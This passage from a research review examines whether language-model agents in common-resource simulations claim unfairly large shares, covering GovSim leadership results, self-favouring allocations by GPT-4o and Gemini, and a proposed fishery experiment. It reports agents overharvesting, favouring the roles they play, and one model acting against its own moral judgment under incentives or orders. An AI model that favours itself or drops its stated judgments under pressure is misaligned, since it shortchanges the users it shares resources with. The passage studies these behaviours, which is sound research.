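Telling the models to be altruistic did not prevent this. The researchers tested three models with altruistic, balanced and self-interested instructions, and in all nine combinations at least one household ended the century in debt. With DeepSeek-R1, the poorest household owed about 1,200 units of money under the altruistic instruction and about 7,100 under the self-interested one. But with QwQ-32B, the balanced instruction left the poorest household slightly worse off than the self-interested one did.

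Even an upstream farmer that wanted to share water fairly may not have known enough to do so. The prompt covered the expected water supply, the farmer's own past yield and costs, and the income it needed to live on, but apparently not what the households downstream needed.

A tax on water use worked much better than relying on farmers' good intentions. In the solver version, each farmer paid τ × its own planned fields × the total number of fields that it and its neighbour planned. With τ at 0.25, an upstream farmer planning six fields would pay 15 and a downstream farmer planning four would pay 10. Every household then ended with more than 4,000 units, and the community kept both its farms and its fish. A solver made these choices, so language-model farmers might respond differently to the same tax.

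The researchers also simulated a central authority that gave every household the same number of fields. It avoided problems for longer than the language models did, but it eventually misjudged the river's flow. Farming then collapsed because the total number of fields was too high, even though the shares were equal.

### When agents value the resource differently

Agents can also have equal access to a resource but value it differently. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents repeatedly choose a quantity *x* to use. An agent that values each unit at *b* earns *x*(*b* − *X*), where *X* is the total that all agents choose, so each unit used lowers every agent's earnings per unit. The resource does not shrink between rounds, unlike a fish stock.

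When two agents both value a unit at 15 and act purely selfishly, each takes 5 units and earns 25. If both cut back to 3.75 units, each earns about 28. The Gemini agents started at 5 units and reached 3.75 by the fifth round, without talking.

Yao and colleagues then made the two valuations unequal. The agents kept taking similar amounts when the gap was small, but each chose what was best for itself when the gap was large. The change was sudden, though the paper doesn't say how large the gap was when it happened. The researchers suggest that agents try to match one another until they would have to give up too much to do so.

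Their formula shows why a switch could make sense. Suppose one agent values a unit at 15 and the other at 12.

| | Agent with valuation 15 | Agent with valuation 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take 3.75 units | earns 28.1 | earns 16.9 |
| Both play selfishly | takes 6, earns 36 | takes 3, earns 9 |

The first agent does better when both are selfish, while the second does better when both take the same amount. If the second agent's valuation is below about 14.1, selfish play is more profitable for the first agent than any equal split, so the first agent would have reason to abandon equality regardless of what it thought was fair.

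In their explanations, the agents consistently assumed that the others valued the resource as much as they did, although they did not know each other's valuations. This bears on fairness judgments because a user who makes this mistake will misjudge what others need, and the result could look like bias in its own favour. The evidence for cooperation also warrants some caution, because at least one prompt included an explanation that mutual restraint would be beneficial and a recommendation to punish anyone who took advantage of it.

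Differences in wealth had a similar effect in a simpler game. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), people and language-model agents decided how much of their money to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before the group shared it equally. Among both people and agents, participants with $80 gave less on average when starting amounts varied than when everyone had $80, while those with $20 or $50 gave about the same in both cases. The richest participants may have thought it fair to give about as much as everyone else, a rule that favors them, or they may have given less because they expected less from poorer partners.

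### Elected leaders

In SovSim, power meant the ability to take more, but leaders can also influence a commons by proposing rules and controlling information. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added such leaders to GovSim. Eight agents shared a stock for up to six rounds, and the researchers gave possible leaders personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. In some groups, four candidates each wrote a harvesting policy at the start of every round and the other agents voted. Only the winner saw what each agent had harvested, and the winner then reported to the group.

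Across the three models tested, groups with elected leaders harvested 55 percent more in total than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. The table shows the results for GPT-4o agents that the researchers had told to be honest. The remaining stock doubled on average each round, so a full stock of 100 could sustain a harvest of about 6.25 units per agent.

| Leadership | Rounds survived | Total harvest | Leader's own harvest per round |
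|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 118 | – |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 | varies |
| Appointed, prosocial | 5.8 | 221 | 4.9 |
| Appointed, altruistic | 5.2 | 182 | 3.0 |
| Appointed, individualistic | 3.2 | 165 | 9.1 |
| Appointed, competitive | 1.1 | 101 | 34.7 |

Faulkner and colleagues conclude that elected leadership gives the best outcomes, but in their study an appointed prosocial leader did better on survival and total harvest. Elections mainly protect a group from ending up with a bad leader. Voters usually chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes.

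The gain over groups with no leader may also be partly due to differences in membership. Every elected-leader group contained four candidates, at least one of them prosocial, and most of these groups also had an altruist. The leaderless groups contained only neutral agents. A few members who harvest very little can make a stock last longer whether or not anyone elects them.

The groups with appointed leaders are better evidence that leadership itself matters, because only one agent in each had a special personality. A single prosocial leader raised survival from 1.9 rounds to 5.8, far more than its own modest harvest could have achieved, so it must have influenced the other seven. A competitive leader took about a third of the stock in the first round, and the whole group took nearly all of it. The other seven therefore averaged roughly 9 units each, which was too much to sustain even if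 the leader had taken none.

Elections did not make the harvest more equal. On a scale where 1 means equal harvests, groups with elected leaders scored 0.79, compared with 0.76 for groups with no leader and 0.97 for groups under an appointed prosocial leader. Competitive candidates kept taking large harvests after losing the vote, while altruists took very little.

### What it means for unequal agents to act alike

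Universalization could help unequal users because it makes them look beyond their own position. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) found that adults and children facing unfamiliar situations adopt moral rules that would have better consequences if everyone followed them. But unequal users first have to decide what counts as doing the same thing.

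Setting one limit for everyone, as in the warning that Piatti and colleagues gave their GovSim agents, amounts to equal division and can offer small users more than they ask for. A percentage rule can lead to overuse when users are unequal. In SovSim's symmetric game, "take half of what you are allowed" is sustainable because the four agents take $15 each. If everyone follows the same rule in the king game, the peasants take $45 in total and the king takes half of the remaining $75. The total is $82.50, well above the sustainable $60.

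Unequal users who agree on a total may still disagree about how to reach it. In *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) analyse two people of unequal wealth who each decide how much to give to a public good and how much to keep. Each person's satisfaction is ln *B* + ln *c*, where *B* is the total given and *c* is what that person keeps, so each person prefers outcomes with a higher *B* × *c*.

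Suppose a person with wealth *e* gives *b* and asks what would happen if everyone changed their contribution by the same factor, *a*. The person's satisfaction would be ln(*aB*) + ln(*e* − *ab*), where *B* is the total contribution. The person has no reason to want a change if satisfaction is highest at *a* = 1, which happens when *b* is half of *e*. Everyone therefore gives half of their wealth, which is equal sacrifice.

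The person could instead ask what would happen if everyone multiplied the amount they kept by the same factor. By this reasoning, the two should together keep half their combined wealth. They could divide that half in different ways, but the simplest is for both to keep the same amount, which is equal outcome. The table applies both ideas to one person with 100 units and another with 200.

| | Poorer person | Richer person | *B* × *c* for the poorer | *B* × *c* for the richer |
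|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | gives 0, keeps 100 | gives 100, keeps 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Equal sacrifice | gives 50, keeps 50 | gives 100, keeps 100 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| Equal outcome | gives 25, keeps 75 | gives 125, keeps 75 | 11,250 | 11,250 |

The equal-sacrifice and equal-outcome versions of universalization both raise 150 units for the public good. The richer person prefers equal sacrifice, while the poorer person prefers equal outcome and would even choose no cooperation over equal sacrifice. Sloev and Lianos prove that in their model the poorer person prefers no cooperation to equal sacrifice whenever the other person is more than 25 percent richer.

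If each person follows the version that suits them, the poorer one gives 25 units and the richer one gives 100. The public good then gets 125 units instead of 150, and the two people keep 175 in total, although both principles allow them only 150. This gives a group egocentrism index of about 1.17. Both people could still truthfully say they had asked what would happen if everyone did the same.

*Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) narrows the choice by proposing that people act alike if their actions together divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally, measured from what each would get without cooperating. Cooperating then leaves nobody worse off. In the example, this rules out equal sacrifice, because when 150 units go to the public good, the poorer person has to keep about 67 to do as well as before. People could still disagree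 about whether to divide the gains equally or proportionally.

In a single round of SovSim's king game, a division that starts from what each player would get without cooperation would not favour the king. If everyone is selfish, the three peasants take $30 each before the king moves, the king takes the last $30, and all four earn $10. The o4-mini groups came close to this, with nearly equal earnings from a pool that lasted little more than a round. A king earns more than the peasants only if they hold back first, so dividing the gains from cooperation equally would give the king no more than anyone else.

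## Whether language models judge their own share more generously, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can ask a language model to judge the same division of a shared resource while playing different users. If it calls a larger share fair for whichever user it is playing, its judgment favours its own role. Few researchers have made this comparison, and the results differ from model to model. Others have asked models related questions, such as whether their own share is acceptable or who deserves credit for joint work. A model could favour itself in answering these without claiming too much of a resource.

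### The same division from different positions

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. They gave each model ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire by Herreiner and Puppe, 100 times each. They repeated two of the problems after telling the model that it was one of the recipients.

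In the first of these two problems, three people share four goods, which they value as follows.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

Several divisions could be considered fair. One gives good 3 to Person 1, good 1 to Person 2 and the other two goods to Person 3, so that each person values their own share at exactly 45. Another gives them shares they value at 47, 48 and 43, and nobody would prefer someone else's share. A third gives every good to the person who values it most. This produces the highest total, but Person 2 gets 93 and Person 3 gets 20. Of the people who answered the questionnaire, 26 percent chose the first division, 26 percent the second and 9 percent the third.

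The second problem has the same form but different values. The table shows what Person 2 and Person 3 received, in that order, in each model's most common answer. The model's own amount is in bold.

| Problem | Model | No role | Model is Person 2 | Model is Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93 and 20 | **48** and 20 | 45 and **25** |
| First | Llama 3 70B | 93 and 20 | **93** and 20 | 93 and **20** |
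| First | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 and 43 | **48** and 43 | 48 and **23** |
| First | GPT-4o | 48 and 43 | **48** and 43 | 45 and **52** |
| Second | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 and 52 | **40** and 54 | 20 and **97** |
| Second | Llama 3 70B | 20 and 97 | **20** and 97 | 20 and **97** |
| Second | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 and 52 | **40** and 54 | 40 and **54** |
| Second | GPT-4o | 60 and 52 | **20** and 97 | 60 and **54** |

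Compared with its answer when it had no role, a model gave itself more in three of the 16 cases, less in four and the same in nine. The rises from 52 to 54 do not count as gains, because the second problem had slightly different values when the model was a recipient.

Three of the four apparent sacrifices helped nobody. As Person 2 in the first problem, Gemini left good 1 unassigned, though it was worth 45 to Person 2. Claude also left a good unassigned in each problem. Hosseini and Khanna observed that Claude tends to give each person one highly valued item and discard the rest, so its losses may come from a crude method of dividing. Only GPT-4o, as Person 2 in the second problem, gave up a good that another person received.

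Comparing a model's answers in its two roles is more informative, because the model is a recipient both times and the values are identical. Gemini always gave the person it was playing more than it gave that person from the other role. GPT-4o did the same in the first problem but the reverse in the second, where it gave each person about 40 less when playing that person. Llama's usual answer did not depend on its role, and Claude's did only once, when it gave less to the person it was playing.

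In the second problem, Gemini claimed the same good for itself as Person 2 and as Person 3, so two copies acting on its answers would both claim it. GPT-4o assigned that good to the other person from both positions, so two copies would leave it unclaimed.

Someone who wanted the worst-off person to do as well as possible could also defend GPT-4o's self-favouring answer in the first problem. By taking goods 3 and 4 as Person 3, GPT-4o raised its own payoff from 43 to 52, but it also raised the lowest payoff in the group from 43 to 45. Messick and Sentis suspected that people, too, choose principles that happen to suit them.

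None of this is strong evidence about models in general. Some of the most common answers were still infrequent. GPT-4o gave its most common answer as Person 2 in the first problem only 20 times out of 100. The order of the people in the prompt could also matter more than the model's role. When Hosseini and Khanna listed the three people in the first problem in a different order, Claude's most common answer fell from 77 to 4 percent of responses. All four models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

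The recipients also differed only in their tastes. None could cite past use or greater need, so the problems had little of the ambiguity that unequal fishing groups face. People's answers to the second problem did not change significantly when they became a recipient, although people do favour themselves in more complex disputes.

### Models are harder to satisfy than people

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on questions that 150 people had already answered. The model played one of four pirates dividing ten items. In some versions it had to say whether its share was acceptable, and in others whether it would swap with another pirate. In one example, the pirate values its own items at $58, slightly less than a quarter of the $241 total, and another pirate's items at $93.

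Most models demanded more than people did. When everyone's items were visible, people accepted 86 percent of shares that met or came close to the standard of a quarter each. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 19 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 14 percent. Some people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, but most models never did. When a swap would benefit both sides, all the models swapped more than 80 percent of the time, while people did so less than half the time.

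A model may reject 24 percent for itself without favouring itself, if it judges that no pirate should get less than a quarter. Four users who each insist on a quarter have compatible claims. To tell whether a model favours itself, researchers would have to ask the same model about another pirate's share. Han and colleagues did not include such a condition, but they suggest studying impartial judgments in future work.

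The models' strong preference for divisions that leave nobody envious could even lead a model representing a large commercial fleet to argue against the fleet's interests. If every association values a ton of fish equally, only an equal split leaves no association wanting another's quota. However, the pirates in the audit had no past catches or livelihoods, so the audit cannot show whether models would keep to this standard once they had an argument against it.

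Han and colleagues also found that the written reasoning of three models depended on the question. The models tended to apply a fairness standard when asked whether a share was acceptable. When asked whether to swap, they reasoned only about their own gain in 65 to 97 percent of cases, except where the division already left nobody envious. In a fishery, a model might likewise apply a fairness rule when asked what share it deserves but calculate its own profit when asked how much to catch.

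### Credit for success and blame for failure

People often exaggerate their contribution to joint work, which can lead them to exaggerate the reward they deserve. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar tendency in 800 agents running on Llama-3.3-70B and compared them with 764 people.

The participants foraged in pairs. Each chose one of nine locations, and the pair went to the midpoint between the two choices. Locations further along offered more food but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The partners shared all gains and losses equally. After each round, each participant rated their own share of the credit or blame from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own).

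On average, the agents' share of the credit for successes was 0.031 higher than their share of the blame for failures. For people the gap was 0.081. The agents' answers were also much more uniform, with 74 percent at the exact midpoint of the scale.

Adding the average answers of the partner who chose the safer location and the partner who chose the riskier one gives a rough measure of how far their claims overlap. The gap between the credit and blame each partner takes does not measure overlap, because two partners who each take 70 percent of both have no gap but together claim 140 percent of the credit.

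| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Credit claimed by the safer partner | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Credit claimed by the riskier partner | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Total credit claimed | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| Blame accepted by the safer partner | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Blame accepted by the riskier partner | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Total blame accepted | 0.92 | 1.00 |

By this measure, the agents overclaimed credit almost as much as people did, but unlike people, agent partners together accepted all the blame. When both partners had chosen the same location, each agent took exactly half the credit on average, while each person took 52 percent. The agents therefore overclaimed only when they had chosen different locations.

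Judging credit is still different from judging a fair share. Thompson and Loewenstein treated contributions and entitlements as separate sources of ambiguity, and a claim to more credit implies a claim to a larger share only if rewards should follow contributions. Suppose two crews have restored a fish stock and can now take 1,000 tons between them, and each believes it did 60 percent of the work. If both think the catch should reflect the work, each will consider 600 tons fair, and their claims will exceed the limit by 200 tons. If both favour equal division, each will claim only 500 tons. In the foraging task, the rewards were always equal, so claiming more credit did not mean claiming more food.

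The agents' judgments were also only weakly related to their behaviour. Okada and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant's choices gave to the partner's preferences. People who gave those preferences more weight showed a smaller gap between credit and blame, with a correlation of −0.25, or −0.13 after adjusting for how far apart the partners' choices were. For agents the correlation was only −0.15, and after the same adjustment it was −0.04, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn that an agent's statements about responsibility may not reveal what governs its decisions. The share an agent calls fair might be an equally poor predictor of how much it harvests.

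Okada and colleagues tested only one model and gave the agents cautious, neutral or bold personalities. Other studies have found that models judge themselves differently from how they judge others. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports that agents explain a failure differently depending on whether they caused it or observed it. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models condemned a person for making a statistical judgment that the models also made. The paper acknowledges that the models may have assumed the person was acting from prejudice, in which case they were not judging the same behaviour by two standards.

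### Fair shares in commons simulations

Researchers do not appear to have asked unequal agents in language-model simulations of shared resources what share would be fair for each of them. Piatti and colleagues say that agents in GovSim must negotiate what they believe to be their fair share, but the researchers measured what the agents caught. Other researchers have set the fair share themselves. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* counts a harvest as overuse if it exceeds an equal share of the sustainable total. In the contribution game of *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), the fair share is the group's target divided by four, or 15 tokens each. Both definitions assume equal division, which unequal users may dispute.

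Inferring a sense of fairness from behaviour is also risky. Yao and colleagues found that their agents acted erratically when they could see only the group's total use of the resource, although that total was all they needed to calculate their earnings. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents have a built-in notion of fairness. But agents that simply copy one another would have the same difficulty, because they could not see how much each of the others had used.

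Gupta, Zhong and colleagues came closest to recording fair shares in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025). Agents in their simulation share a renewable stock without being told how their actions affect their payoffs. Each has a "personal normative belief", its preferred limit on its own harvest. In the version with simple programmed agents, this belief is a number, and the group adopts the median of the members' proposals. In the language-model version, each agent proposes a short rule in words, the group votes, and the winning rule guides the next round.

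An agent's limit on its own harvest is not enough to show whether it judges its own share more generously. If ten agents share a stock that can sustain a harvest of 100 units and each limits itself to 12, each might think it deserves more than the others, or all ten might overestimate the stock. Gupta and colleagues would have had to ask each agent what limit was right for the other nine to distinguish these explanations. Their agents also had identical roles, so none had an unequal claim to defend.

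### An experiment to connect judgment and harvest

Researchers could adapt the 1996 fishery experiment by Wade-Benzoni and colleagues to language models. Four copies of one model would represent fishing associations that share a stock and have past catches of 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 tons. The total catch the stock can sustain would be 2,500 tons. The case should use an invented species and new figures, because the model's training data may include descriptions of the original exercise.

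Researchers would first ask each agent privately how many tons it would be fair for each of the four associations, including its own, to take. The four numbers add up to the total catch the agent considers acceptable. The agent would then predict the others' catches and choose its own. Asking people about fairness first might change how much they harvest. With agents, researchers can avoid this problem by copying each one just before the harvest, asking one copy what is fair, and letting the other fish.

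The same model would also judge the case without representing anyone, which gives a baseline for each role. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) found that models were less likely to classify a sentence as fair if it addressed someone as "you". If only the agents with roles read about "your catch", the pronoun alone could change their answers. The questions should therefore refer to every association by name in all conditions. They should also list the associations in a different order each time.

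The form of the answer also affects the result. Hosseini and Khanna found that GPT-4o proposed perfectly equal payoffs only once in 100 attempts at the second problem, but chose them more than 80 percent of the time when given a list of options. Agents should name their own figures, since they will also choose their own harvests. A separate group could choose between equal, proportional and equal-loss division, to show whether agents in each role prefer the rule that favors them.

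The group egocentrism index would be calculated from the average share that agents in each role claim for themselves. If answers within a role have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 100 independent answers per role would be enough to estimate the index to within about 0.02. That would be precise enough to detect a difference of 0.09, which was the difference between unequal and identical users in 1996.

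A symmetric control would give every association a past catch of 1,250 tons. If the bias comes from choosing a convenient rule, it should disappear in this control, because all three rules give equal shares. With unequal catches, agents that always chose the rule best for them would claim 1,333, 833, 667 and 500 tons, an index of 1.33. The smallest association would claim only 500 tons because equal division gives nobody more than their past catch. If the index is equally high in both conditions, the agents may be inflating their claims only because they represent someone.

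*Audit Without Verification* (2026) shows why such controls matter. GPT agents working in a chain of companies correctly traced a fault 6 percent of the time when it began in their own company and 37 percent when it began in another. This difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for each agent's position in the chain. An agent at the point where the fault entered saw it arrive in the incoming material and blamed an earlier step, which could look like protecting its own company.

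The experiment also needs to test whether the model can calculate the sustainable total, both as an outsider and while playing a role. Models that fail should be analyzed separately, since their overuse may be unrelated to fairness.

Finally, the instructions should vary. Some agents would receive only the facts, and others would also be told to maximise their own association's harvest. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) suggests that this could make a large difference. A small model, OLMo-3-7B, took an action it had judged wrong in 10 percent of scenarios when it had no incentive to do so, 19 percent when it had one, and 58 percent when an operator explicitly ordered the action. The researchers selected these scenarios partly for how the model acted in them, so the percentages do not describe its ordinary behaviour. An agent ordered to maximise its catch could likewise take far more than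 it considers fair.

### What each cause of overuse predicts

Suppose every group catches 3,000 tons, 500 too many. The agents' answers before the harvest would differ depending on what caused the excess. The figures are invented, and each row assumes only one cause.

| Cause of overuse | Total called sustainable | Sum of shares agents call fair for themselves | Index | Excess each expects from the other three | Remedy that should lower the catch to 2,500 |
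|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased fairness judgments | 2,500 | 3,000 | 1.20 | 0 | An accepted neutral division |
| Self-interest | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 0 | Removing the incentive to take more |
| Expecting others to take too much | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 375 | Reliable evidence of others' restraint |
| Misjudging the resource | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0 | The correct sustainable total |

In the first row, the model without a role might favour proportional division, which gives 1,000, 750, 500 and 250 tons. Each agent with a role would claim 125 tons more for its own association and judge the others' shares to be correspondingly smaller. In the last row, agents would claim 1,200, 900, 600 and 300 tons. Every claim is again too large, but the agents agree on the proportions, and the model would make the same mistake without a role.

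Real groups would probably show a mixture. If *S* is the sustainable total, *F* is the total that all members of a group consider fair, *E* is the index and *H* is the harvest, then

*H* − *S* = (*H* − *EF*) + (*E* − 1)*F* + (*F* − *S*).

The first part is what agents take beyond the shares they call fair, the second comes from overlapping claims, and the third comes from accepting too large a total. For example, suppose a group with an index of 1.10 considers 2,600 tons a fair total and catches 3,300. Of its 800-ton excess, 440 tons are catch beyond what members called fair, 260 come from overlapping claims, and 100 come from too large a total.

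Changing the conditions would then help to explain the 440 tons. If the catch falls by 400 tons when agents are no longer told to maximise their own harvest, while the index and the fair total stay the same, the instruction made them take more without changing their view of fairness. If the index falls too, the instruction also influenced what they called fair. If the catch falls only when agents receive reliable information about the others' plans, the cause was distrust.

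The formula only divides up the excess and does not show that agents took more because they considered a larger share fair. To test that, researchers could give a random half of the groups a neutral expert's division, as suggested earlier for the 1996 experiment. If these agents made smaller claims and caught less, while their expectations of one another stayed the same, fairness judgments would be a likely cause of the difference. Researchers would need to check those expectations because, in Epley and colleagues' experiments, people who considered others' views made smaller claims but took more.

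Researchers should report the results for each model separately. If one model had an index of 1.15 and another 0.85, the average would be 1.00 and neither would seem biased. Yet four copies of the first would claim 2,875 tons, and four copies of the second would leave 375 tons they could safely have caught.
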